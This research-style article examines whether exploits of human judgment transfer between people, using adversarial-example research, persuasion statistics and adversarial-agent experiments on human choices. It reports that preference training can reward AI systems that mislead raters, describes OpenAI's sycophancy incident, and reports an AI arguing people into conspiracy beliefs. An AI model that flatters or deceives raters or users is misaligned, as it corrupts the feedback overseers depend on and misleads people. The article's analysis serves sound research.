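# Universal and Personalized Exploits of Human Judgment

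## What it means for an exploit to be universal or personalized

An exploit is an input (a picture, a sentence, an offer, a whole conversation) that reliably moves a person's judgment toward a conclusion chosen in advance, whether or not that conclusion is true or good for them. A universal exploit works on most people without change. For example, a scammer can send the same forged bank letter to a million addresses. A personalized exploit works because someone fitted it to a particular person, and it works less well on others. A caller who poses as a grandson in trouble needs a target who has a grandson, and does better if he knows the grandson's name.

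Few real tricks are fully universal or fully personalized. The bank letter does little to people who bank elsewhere, and the grandson story is a stock script with a blank for the name. The practical question is therefore how much of an exploit's effect carries over to people it was never tried on. Machine learning researchers call this transfer, and they have measured it for years in image classifiers, which are simpler than human judges.

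### One pattern for many images

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "school bus" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Typically, the attacker makes slight changes to the pixels of an ordinary photograph until the label changes, for example from "school bus" to "ostrich", even though the picture still plainly shows a bus.

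An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that it need not be imperceptible, and that machines and humans need not disagree about it. Either requirement would rule out adversarial examples for humans by definition. Without those requirements, experiments can test whether people are vulnerable, and in theirs, brief glimpses of such images did influence human viewers.

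Early attacks handled one picture at a time, and the attacker had to repeat the whole computation for the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single faint pattern could do the job for most pictures at once. Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and v for the pattern. The pattern is universal if, for images x drawn at random from natural photographs,

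P[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.

The first part requires the label to change with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. The second part caps the pattern's size at ξ, because without a cap the attacker could paste a different picture over the original. In one main experiment, no pixel's value could change by more than 10, on a scale where the brightest pixels reach about 250.

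The method for finding v accumulates corrections:

1. Start with a blank pattern and a set of sample images.
2. Add the current pattern to the first image. If the label has already changed, move on.
3. If it has not, compute the smallest extra change that pushes this image over the classifier's decision boundary, the border between one label's territory and another's. Add that change to the pattern.
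4. If the pattern now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest pattern that respects the limit.
5. Go on to the next image, and pass through the set repeatedly until the pattern changes enough labels.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built patterns this way from 10,000 images and tested them on 50,000 others. On six well-known networks, the patterns changed 78 to 94 percent of the labels. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the thousand categories, still changed more than 30 percent of the labels on one network.

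It is surprising that one pattern can change the labels of so many different images, since random noise has much less effect. On a network called CaffeNet, the computed pattern changed 85 percent of labels, while random noise of the same overall size changed 10 percent. The pattern works widely because the classifier is vulnerable in similar directions for different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest route across the decision boundary for each image and found that most of these routes lay within a small set of shared directions. A pattern drawn at random from that set changed 38 percent of labels, with no further optimization.

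These numbers are weaker than they sound because they count any changed label, so a bus mislabeled as a teapot counts the same as a bus mislabeled as an ostrich. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2020 survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, separates such non-targeted attacks from targeted ones, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer beforehand. An exploit of human judgment is targeted by definition, since someone chose its conclusion in advance. It therefore has to meet a stricter requirement, such as getting a jury to acquit rather than just confusing it.

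### Most inputs, or most judges

The formal condition concerns how a pattern performs across images on one fixed network, so it leaves open whether the same pattern works on another network. "Universal" can therefore mean that an attack works on most inputs or that it works on most models, and these two senses are easy to confuse.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the second sense as well, by trying each network's pattern on the other five.

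| Network used to build the pattern | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

Every pattern worked best on the network it was made for, but remained fairly effective on the others. A pattern's success on its own network did not reliably predict how well it transferred. The VGG-F and CaffeNet patterns were the strongest on their own networks and transferred well to each other's, but changed fewer than half the labels on the remaining four. The VGG-19 pattern was the weakest on its own network, but changed at least 53 percent of the labels on every network.

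An exploit can also be universal in one of the two senses and barely universal in the other. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes an attack on driving planners, networks that plan a car's path from camera images. The attack used one fixed pattern for each of four planners and applied it to every frame from the targeted camera, so each pattern was universal over inputs. When applied unchanged to the other planners, the patterns had almost no effect on those with a different architecture and a partial effect within one family of related designs.

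Attackers can make an exploit transfer better to new models by developing it on many models, so that it depends less on the quirks of any one. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) targeted CLIP encoders, networks that convert images and captions into comparable lists of numbers and that many larger AI systems use to process pictures. The paper tested each pattern on nine encoders that had not been used to make it. A pattern computed on a single encoder reduced the nine encoders' classification performance by 48 percent on average. The reduction rose to 69 percent when the search could draw on a pool of 16 encoders and to 76 percent with a pool of 64, so most of the gain came from the first 16.

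With people, the important kind of universality is universality across judges. Suppose a man gives in to flattery whatever the subject. Flattery is then universal over inputs for him, and someone who knows this can exploit it, but that knowledge doesn't help them manipulate anyone else. An exploit endangers a whole population only when it works on judges its maker never studied.

### Why an attack carries over

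*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of transfer between networks. The paper argues that image collections contain many cues that predict the right label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Networks learn these cues, which people do not notice, because training rewards anything that helps predict the label.

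In their central experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another category, then relabeled it with that category. To a human, every new label looks wrong. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures. On a standard dataset with ten categories, where guessing would score 10 percent, the new network scored 63 percent. In a harsher version, each category always took the label of one fixed other category, so relying on the visible content would consistently give a wrong answer. The score was still 44 percent. The small alterations must therefore have carried real information about the categories.

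Two networks that learn from similar pictures will pick up many of the same brittle cues, so an attack that reverses those cues will transfer from one to the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the mislabeled collection. Attacks on the original network transferred most often to the designs that learned the most from that collection.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested models on handwritten digits and malware detection, and found that the decision boundaries of two different models usually lay closer to each other than to the data. A change that moves an input slightly past one boundary will therefore usually move it past the other. But they also built a modified set of digits on which attacks fail to transfer between a linear model and a slightly more complex one. Two models can thus both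 be accurate and easy to fool without being fooled by the same attacks. The same could be true of people, so evidence that nearly everyone is gullible about something would not show that any one trick works on nearly everyone.

Other work suggests that whether an attack transfers depends on how the models resemble each other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that attacks hardly transfer between two networks of the same design if one learned from labeled examples and the other by contrastive learning, a method that teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture. A network's weak points depend on its training task as well as its architecture and data. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) is closer to the case of separate individuals because it also compares models for different wearers of body sensors. Attacks transferred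 well between models that had learned similar features and poorly where the features overlapped less.

Humans have counterparts to shared data and shared training. They have much the same eyes and memory, learn from overlapping surroundings, and within a culture pick up common habits of judging whom to trust and what price is fair. An exploit that works through any of these should work on many people, while one that works through a private history, such as an old family quarrel or a half-finished degree, should not. This is an analogy, and it doesn't quantify how widely an exploit would work.

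For an exploit to transfer between people, they would have to respond alike to the same words and images, but their brains would not need to be wired the same way. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that if two networks compute exactly the same function through different internal representations, any change to the input harms both equally. A change made directly to the internals of one will generally not have the same effect on the other, but a persuader can only change inputs. The result only partly supports transfer between people, because the proof assumes identical responses, and experiments have to establish how similar people's responses are.

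An attacker can often read a neural network's parameters and calculate which change to its input will do the most damage. Nobody can do that with a brain, so exploits of human judgment come from trial and error, from theory, or from trying on one judge what worked on another.

### The people who rate AI systems

Whether an exploit is universal or personalized matters to AI developers because they use human judgments to train their systems. In preference training, developers collect judgments of a system's outputs from people called raters, usually fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. Some raters are paid, such as the crowd workers discussed in Anthropic's system card for the model Claude Opus 4.8. Others are ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 ChatGPT update that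 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI thinks this change, combined with others, may have helped make the model too eager to please. Preference training reinforces whatever raises ratings, and misleading the rater can raise them. A varied pool of raters reduces the advantage of a misleading answer that works only on some of them, but if the answer works on nearly everyone, most raters in a larger and more varied pool will still make the same mistake.

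### Persuasion as a stand-in for deception

Most experiments on people measure persuasion rather than deception. Researchers show participants a message and record how far their attitudes move. Such movement can be healthy, since a good argument should change people's attitudes. A message that moves everybody equally may be a universal exploit in the harmful sense, or it may be a good reason. The definition of an exploit covers movement toward both true and false beliefs, so persuasion results are directly relevant to it. They are relevant to being misled only if the same means would have moved people about as far toward something false.

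Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In their first study, 1,092 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of the chatbot model GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two shifts could easily be due to chance. An automated fact-check across all their studies rated 91 percent of the theories false. GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards produced much the same result.

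When told to use only accurate arguments, the ordinary model's push toward conspiracy belief dropped from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while its push away from it stayed near 11. Persuasion is therefore a fair proxy for being misled when the persuader is free to say anything and the listener cannot easily check it, but a poor one when the persuader must stick to the facts, because that gives true conclusions an advantage.

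Even in the free-for-all version, arguing for a theory and arguing against it had more similar effects on average than on individuals. Arguing against a theory moved 16 percent of participants by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7 percent that far. An experiment on honest persuasion could therefore get the average effect of deception about right but misjudge how that effect varies from person to person, which is what matters for whether exploits are universal. The difference was even larger for behavior. When Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts, the debunking conversations changed the posts considerably and the conspiracy-promoting ones hardly changed them, so a shift in people's beliefs is weak evidence about what they will repeat.

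## Splitting an exploit's effect into shared and personal parts

Two messages can have the same average effect on a population and still differ greatly in whom they affect. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) illustrates this with sets of graphs that all show an average effect of 0.1. In one graph, the effect is 0.1 for everyone. In another, it is positive for some people and negative for others, and in a third, most people don't react while a few react strongly. Only the first treatment works like a universal exploit, but an experiment that reports just the average would give the same result for all of them.

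To separate such cases, write the treatment effect as a sum. The effect of message m on person i is the difference between the judgment that i makes after receiving m and the judgment that i would have made without it:

effect of m on i = μ + a_m + b_i + g_im.

Here μ is the average effect over all the messages and people under comparison, and a_m is how much better or worse than that average message m does. The shared effect of message m is μ + a_m. The term b_i is person i's susceptibility relative to the average person's, so it is positive when these messages generally move that person more than average. Whatever remains is the fit effect g_im, which statisticians call an interaction. By construction, the a's average zero over messages and the b's average zero over people. The g's average zero both across people for each message and across messages for each person.

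This example assumes three messages and three equal groups of people whose members respond alike. The entries are attitude changes in percentage points (pp).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Message B | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Message C | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Average | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Group 2's response to message B splits into 4.2 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 3.6 = 8. Message B is slightly less effective than the average message (−0.2), and the group is barely more susceptible than the others (+0.4), so the response exceeds the overall average of 4.2 almost entirely because of the fit between the message and the group (+3.6).

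All four terms depend on which messages and people are in the comparison. A man might be easy to influence with messages about money and hard to influence with messages about health, so his b_i would change with the mix of messages. Researchers also use the same sum, with laboratories in place of people, to study whether an effect varies from site to site.

### What tailoring can gain

The return to tailoring is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect when everyone gets the best single message. In the example, the best single message is A, which averages 5 pp. A persuader who knows everyone's group would send A to group 1, B to group 2 and C to group 3, for effects of 6, 8 and 7 pp. These average 7 pp, so the return is 2 pp.

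Putting the four-term sum into this definition gives

return = average over i of [ max over m of (a_m + g_im) ] − max over m of a_m.

Both μ and b_i have dropped out. A person's susceptibility, b_i, adds the same amount to the effect of every message they might get, so it can't change which message is best for them, and it averages to zero over people. Suppose message A moves a credulous man by 20 percentage points and a skeptical one by 3, while B moves them by 18 and 1. The first man is far more susceptible, but A is the better choice for both, so tailoring the message gains nothing. Knowing who is susceptible helps a scammer decide whom to approach, but not what to say.

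Fit effects are necessary for a return but do not guarantee one. Suppose A moves the credulous man by 20 pp and the skeptic by 2, while B moves them by 10 and 1. A's lead over B is 10 pp with the credulous man and only 1 pp with the skeptic, so some of the g's are not zero, but A is still best for both. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, make the general point that personalizing helps only if different people do best with different interventions. Statisticians call such a reversal a qualitative interaction. In a quantitative interaction, the effects differ in size but keep the same sign. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) credits the distinction to a 1985 paper by Gail and Simon.

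Tailoring also depends on identifying each person's group correctly. Suppose that in the three-group example the persuader does this with probability p, and otherwise sends one of the two wrong messages at random. The wrong messages move the three groups by an average of 2.5, 3 and 3 pp, or 2.83 pp overall. Tailoring then yields 7p + 2.83(1 − p), which exceeds the 5 pp from message A only when p is above about 0.52. Guessing at random, which is right a third of the time, yields 4.2 pp, less than sending everyone A. A persuader who is right 70 percent of the time gains only 0.75 pp over message A, out of a possible 2 pp.

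Wrong guesses also weaken persuasion in practice. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations after people read appeals written for their own demographic group, for a different group or for no particular group. Appeals aimed at the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly aimed appeals beat generic ones in only one.

Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, derive a formula for the return with two messages, assuming normally distributed responses. Let d be the gap between the two messages' averages, σ the standard deviation of people's responses to each message, and ρ the correlation between one person's responses to the two. The difference between a person's two responses then has standard deviation s = σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and

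return = s·φ(d/s) − d·[1 − Φ(d/s)],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Take σ = 5 pp and d = 2 pp. If the two responses are uncorrelated, the return is 1.9 pp. If they correlate at 0.9, it falls to 0.2 pp, although people vary just as much in their response to each message as before. A high correlation means that the same people respond strongly to everything, so most of the variation is susceptibility.

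Shchetkina and Berman also found in simulations that adding more messages can reduce the gain from tailoring them to individuals. This happens when most messages are about equally good and a few stand out, because a larger set is more likely to include one that is hard to improve on for anyone. Someone who searches widely and finds a strong universal exploit therefore has less reason to tailor.

### Returns in real data

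The gain from personalization varies between settings. Shchetkina and Berman applied five personalization methods to two field experiments on text messages encouraging people to get a flu shot, where the outcome was again behavior. In a Walmart study of about 690,000 people, choosing a text for each recipient worked 4 percent better than sending everyone the best single text. In a study of about 75,000 patients at two health systems, the improvement was 18 percent. The second study had richer records, including each patient's history of flu shots, which explains much of the difference.

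Li and Brunskill found no evidence that personalizing helped in a trial that assigned 647 chronically depressed patients to a drug, psychotherapy or both. They also found no evidence that it helped with small behavioral prompts to nearly 200,000 online students, where the estimated gain in course completion was 0.18 percentage points, give or take 0.26. But picking a joke for each person based on their ratings of 90 others raised the average rating by 0.13 on a 5-point scale, compared with giving everyone the joke with the highest overall rating. The gain was statistically clear but small, even though taste in humor seems about as personal as anything and the data on each person were unusually rich.

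None of these studies involved deception, and political messages have their own return estimates. The results also cover only the rules the researchers could build from the information they had. A null result means those rules gained little, but someone who knew the patients or students better might have gained more.

### Why fit effects are hard to detect

A voter either saw the advertisement or didn't. The review *Causal Inference* (2025) calls the outcome that happened factual and the other counterfactual. Nobody can observe both for the same person at the same moment, so researchers assign people at random and compare averages, which gives the shared effect. To look for personal effects, they usually compare the average effect in one kind of person with that in another, such as women and men.

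An experiment with a single message, however, can't separate susceptibility from fit. If a message moves women 3 pp further than men, women may be easier to move in general (susceptibility), or this message may suit them (fit). Telling these apart requires at least a second message. If women also move 3 pp further than men on that one, the difference looks like susceptibility. If they move no further than men, at least part of the original difference is fit.

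Such comparisons also need very large samples. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose N people take part, half of them get the message, and individual outcomes have standard deviation σ. The estimated average effect is the difference between the two halves' mean outcomes, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction between message and sex is the difference between the message's effects on men and women. Each of those effects is estimated from half as many people, so the interaction's standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's ratio. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the average effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

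For example, suppose attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points and a message moves women by 5 points and men by 3. An experiment with 1,225 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect of 4 points, but it would need 19,600 people to have the same chance of detecting the 2-point difference between women and men.

An experiment with 80 percent power for the average effect has only 10 percent power for an interaction half that size. Gelman calculates that the interactions that do reach statistical significance in such experiments overstate the true interaction more than threefold on average. A literature of small experiments will therefore contain occasional reports of large fit effects even if the real ones are modest.

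The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, which Gelman considers a reasonable default. If the message moves one group by 30 and the other by 10, the factor drops to 4. If it moves one group by 40 and the other not at all, the interaction is as easy to detect as the average effect. So if an exploit works on half the population and fails completely on the other half, an ordinary experiment should reveal the difference, provided the researchers measured the trait that divides the halves. A large study that finds no interaction is therefore good evidence against fit effects of that kind, but only weak evidence against small ones.

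### The illusion of a return

Noisy data will seem to contain fit effects even where none exist. Suppose that three messages each have a true effect of exactly 5 pp in each of three groups, so the return to tailoring is zero, and that every estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 pp. Within a group, the highest of the three estimates will exceed 5 pp by about 1.7 pp on average. If each message's estimates are instead averaged across the groups, the highest of the three averages will exceed 5 pp by only about 1.0 pp, because averaging cancels some of the noise. The difference of 0.7 pp will look like a return to tailoring. With ten groups and equally noisy estimates, this false return grows to about 1.2 pp.

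This is a case of the winner's curse, in which the option that looks best in a sample was probably lucky as well as good. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers search a trial for the patients with the most extreme response and then report an estimate that is too extreme, with too narrow a margin of error. A common remedy is cross-fitting, in which the analyst chooses the winner on one part of the data, measures its effect on another part, and then swaps the parts. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), Berman, Zhang and Zhao found that cross-fitting corrected the bias best when the options were about equally good, but that the uncorrected estimate did better when one option was far ahead.

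A single split of the data can still mislead. When Li and Brunskill repeatedly split the depression data at random and tested for a return to personalization on one half, 8 percent of the splits produced a significant one, so their test averages over many splits. Noise is also a problem for the persuader, who needs much more data to learn the best message for each group than the best one overall. A tailored campaign built on too little data can do worse than a uniform one.

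### From groups to individuals

In the three-group example, everyone in a group responded alike. People in real groups respond differently, and a moderator such as age or party captures only part of the variation between people. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (Ding, Feller and Miratrix, 2016) splits each person's effect into a systematic part, which the measured characteristics explain, and an idiosyncratic part, which they don't. The size of the idiosyncratic part depends on how people's outcomes with the treatment correlate with their outcomes without it. An experiment that records only one of the two outcomes for each person can't determine that correlation.

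A weak moderator may be useless for prediction. *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) considers an experiment in 80 schools with ASSISTments, an online mathematics program. If the program's effect varied moderately between schools, a moderator would have to explain at least 22 percent of that variation for predictions for individual schools to be more accurate than the average effect. If the effect varied only a little, the moderator would have to explain all of the variation.

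For the same reason, equal averages across groups don't show that individuals respond alike. Suppose a scammer tests two forged letters, sending each person only one. Letter X fools 30 percent of its recipients and letter Y fools 20 percent, and the rates are the same for men and women, young and old. These results don't determine how many people the scammer could fool by sending each person the letter that works on them. The share would be 30 percent if everyone who would fall for Y would also fall for X, 50 percent if nobody would fall for both, and somewhere in between if the two groups partly overlap.

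These limits come from a general result in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (Galanter, Carone and colleagues, 2022), which uses a trial's published averages and variances. The paper splits the gain from choosing ideally for each person into a part that comes from knowing the person's group and a further part that comes from knowing the individual. If a trial reports results by group, the first part can be calculated exactly, but the second can only be bounded.

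Galanter and colleagues also point out that the effects of a treatment can vary widely between people even when outcomes are equally spread out with and without it. Several research groups had argued that equal spreads mean individual effects probably vary little, so there is not much to gain from personalizing. But if attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points both with and without a message, the standard deviation of the individual effects could in principle be anywhere from 0, where the message affects everyone identically, to 50 points.

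### What repeated measurement adds

Giving the same person several treatments on several occasions can narrow this range. In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (2018), the statistician Stephen Senn explains why a single occasion is not enough. A headache drug that works every time for 60 percent of people and never for the rest produces the same trial result as one that works for everybody 60 percent of the time, even though only the first drug suits some people and not others.

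In Senn's real example, 71 patients took both a low and a high dose of a drug. Eight of them improved on the low dose but not on the high one, which makes little pharmacological sense. They most likely happened to have a good day on the low dose and a bad day on the high one. People's judgments also fluctuate. Costello and colleagues counted the people whose belief in a conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more after a conversation, but some of that movement may have been ordinary variation in how people answer.

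Medical researchers use n-of-1 trials, in which each patient switches back and forth between treatments in random order, to separate stable differences between patients from good and bad days. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) shows that a set of such trials makes it possible to separate the interaction between patient and treatment from other sources of variation. It also shows how to predict a treatment's effect on one individual. When there is little data on a person, the best estimate relies heavily on the average of everyone else, and it relies more on the person's own data as more is collected. By this logic, a persuader facing a stranger should begin with whatever works best on people in general.

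The method works only if effects wear off, and the effects of persuasion often last. Someone who has already accepted an argument can't be tested on it again as if it were new, and someone who has seen through one trick is on guard against the next. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by showing each person several different messages of each type, such as three fake invoices and three fake prize notices, in random order. They then learn how well each type works on that person, but not how well any single message does.

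First impressions are easier to measure repeatedly. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, had people rate each of 84 voices or 84 faces twice on one characteristic. They divided the variation in ratings into parts due to the voice or face, the rater, and the pairing of the two, plus leftover inconsistency. The first three correspond to a_m, b_i and g_im. Without the second rating, they could not have distinguished the effect of the pairing from inconsistency.

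The rater part is the hardest to interpret, because a person who gives everyone high marks may be easily impressed or may just use the scale generously. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* gives the example of two people who rate the same three images 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7. The second person's ratings are higher, but both people rank the images in the same order.

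For gender, age and health, the shared part of voice impressions was clearly larger than the part due to the pairing of listener and voice. For trustworthiness, friendliness, competence, attractiveness and dominance, the two parts were similar in size. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* found a similar contrast with a simpler method. When people rated unfamiliar faces twice, their two ratings of gender correlated at 0.87, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Much of what was stable in one person's dominance ratings was therefore not shared with others.

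These studies measured impressions, but didn't test whether the impressions were wrong or changed anyone's mind. They suggest that a swindler who uses a trustworthy-sounding voice gets an advantage with listeners in general, and that a voice chosen for a particular listener could work noticeably better.

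## Exploits found on some people and tried on others

Finding an exploit in one group's behavior and then trying it on strangers is the closest human equivalent of trying an attack on a new network. A few experiments have done this with simple games, and others have shown people pictures built to fool networks. These experiments measured quick choices and errors, mostly for small payments. No participant weighed an argument or checked a source, so the results apply to perception and habits of learning, and only loosely to considered judgment.

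### Training an adversary on a simulated player

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, followed the machine learning procedure most closely:

1. They took records of people playing a game under ordinary conditions and trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, to predict each player's next choice.
2. They froze that network and had a second program, the adversary, play against it over and over. The adversary controlled what the simulated player saw or earned, and scored whenever the simulated player behaved as the researchers wanted.
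3. They ran the trained adversary on new people.

The simulated player is needed because the adversary learns by trial and error, over far more games than human volunteers could play.

In the first game, a two-armed bandit, the player chose the left or right square on each of 100 trials and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make the player prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so that it couldn't pay only on the target.

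Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the simulated player to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These new people chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone with no preference. The simulated player had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time, so about three quarters of the bias carried over to the new people. The simulated player is a network that copies human play imperfectly, and the adversary pushes it into situations that rarely come up in ordinary play, so the missing quarter doesn't necessarily reflect differences between people.

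The adversary worked by hiding rewards. In simulations, it first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the player settled on the target, it assigned the other square's rewards to trials when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player missed most of them. It also began rewarding the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later, and did so more often for a while if the player strayed. Some simulated players would try the other square once, get nothing and go back. The adversary then put a reward on the square they had just left. Every smiley face marked a real reward, but the player saw an unrepresentative sample of a schedule that rewarded both squares equally.

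Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. They then swapped the two adversaries. The table shows how often each opponent chose the target.

| Adversary trained against | Simulated human player | Q-learning player |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human player | 76.4% | 55.2% |
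| Q-learning player | 58.1% | 73.4% |

The adversary built to exploit Q-learning lost most of its effect on people, and the one built to exploit people lost most of its effect on Q-learning. The adversary for people worked much better on 157 new people than on the algorithm, so people seem to share ways of learning from reward that Q-learning lacks. An exploit can therefore be nearly universal among people and still depend heavily on how its targets learn.

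The second game was a go/no-go task, in which players had to press the space bar when a common symbol appeared and hold back when a rare one did. Of the 350 trials, 90 percent called for a press. The adversary could only rearrange the rare symbols. New players facing the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the symbols in random order. That is 23 percent more errors, though still only about one trial in thirty. Both averages leave out people who made 32 or more errors, so they describe fairly attentive players. The adversary put more of the rare symbols toward the end, when players had tended to slip more often. It couldn't put them all there, because players would then have needed to stay alert only briefly.

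The third game, a trust game, is the closest of the three to fraud. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as it likes. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues built the simulated investor from the choices of 232 people who had faced a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

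They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to leave both sides with equal earnings. The greedy adversary, tested on 209 new people, earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fair adversary. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it sometimes returned as much as 75 percent to encourage them. Confidence tricksters build trust in much the same way, but the program learned this method from how a few hundred people reacted to random repayments. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, produced a smaller gap in earnings than the other two, so the same technique can also be used to make outcomes fairer.

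### Blind and tracking adversaries

The go/no-go adversary was blind, meaning it received no information about the player. It chose each symbol using only the trial number and how many symbols of each kind had appeared so far. Because the choice was partly random, players saw different sequences, but none was fitted to the player. The bandit and trust-game adversaries tracked the player. After each choice, the real player's action updated the simulated player's memory, which the adversary used to decide its next move.

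A tracking adversary ran the same program, with the same settings, on every player, and nobody had to study a player beforehand. But the sequence of rewards that worked on one player might have failed on the next. The exploit is therefore universal if "the input" means the program, and personalized if it means the rewards the program hands out. The program matters more for how much work an attack takes, because its maker builds it only once. The same question applies to language models that adapt to their users.

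The tracking adversary shifted choices by 20 pp and the blind one added only about two errors, but the tasks are too different for this gap to show the value of tracking. The tracking adversary controlled rewards, while the blind one controlled only the timing of symbols. A preference between two squares is also much easier to shift than the error rate on a very simple task.

A fair comparison needs both kinds of adversary on the same task. Dan and Loewenstein, who devised the bandit task, made this comparison in simulation in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Their blind schedules fixed all the rewards in advance and were the same for every player. A Q-learning player chose the target 64 percent of the time under the best blind schedule they found and 70 percent of the time under a tracking program. The blind schedule's gain over the 50 percent baseline was therefore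 14 points, or 70 percent of the tracking program's 20-point gain. Under a simple rule of thumb, which puts the target's rewards first and the other option's last, the player chose the target 55 percent of the time.

Having the right model of how players learn mattered more than tracking them. When Dan and Loewenstein designed the schedules for a different theory of learning, the blind one got 53 percent and the tracking one 52 percent, which suggests that tracking is of little use with the wrong model. These results are for an algorithm, however, and people may vary more.

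Even on a single task, the gain from tracking would not measure the fit effect, because a tracking adversary also responds to choices that differ between players only by chance. It would keep some of its advantage even if all players had identical habits. To isolate the fit effect, an experimenter could learn about players in one session, fix a schedule for each, and later compare how well each schedule works on the player it was made for and on other people.

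Dan and Loewenstein also announced a competition to find the reward schedules that bias real people most. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports that the organizers recruited 3,521 participants and paired each with a single algorithm. One entry used people's attraction to patterns by rewarding target choices at regular but lengthening intervals and suspending the pattern when the player chose the other side. According to *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the most successful approach was choice engineering, which designs the schedule from a quantitative model of learning. This result again supports using general knowledge of how people learn, although it doesn't show how much a separate model of each player would add.

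### Which players resist

An average of 70 percent target choices could come from a moderate effect on everyone or a strong effect on some people. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examined individual differences in a two-armed bandit and a go/no-go task. It used recurrent networks with only four internal units, small enough to map how a player's preferences develop. These maps show fixed points, which are preferences at which the player would settle if the same thing kept happening. In the bandit task, the fixed point for repeated unrewarded choices was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under the adversary. Zero means indifference, so the adversary reversed the preference.

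Thirty-six percent of the players resisted, and they had been close to indifferent beforehand. Across players, the baseline fixed point correlated at −0.60 with susceptibility, which suggests that an attacker could pick promising targets in advance. The correlation could be inflated if susceptibility is measured as the change from that same baseline. An error that made someone's baseline look too low would then also make their shift look too large, so the two would correlate negatively even if true baselines were unrelated to susceptibility.

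As with a single message, resistance to a single adversary could also reflect either low susceptibility or a poor fit.

### Pictures that fool networks and people

In image experiments, researchers usually build an adversarial example on neural networks, without learning from people, and then show it to human viewers. Since the image uses no information about its viewers, any average effect is one they share, and we can't learn much from it about how much better an image fitted to them could do.

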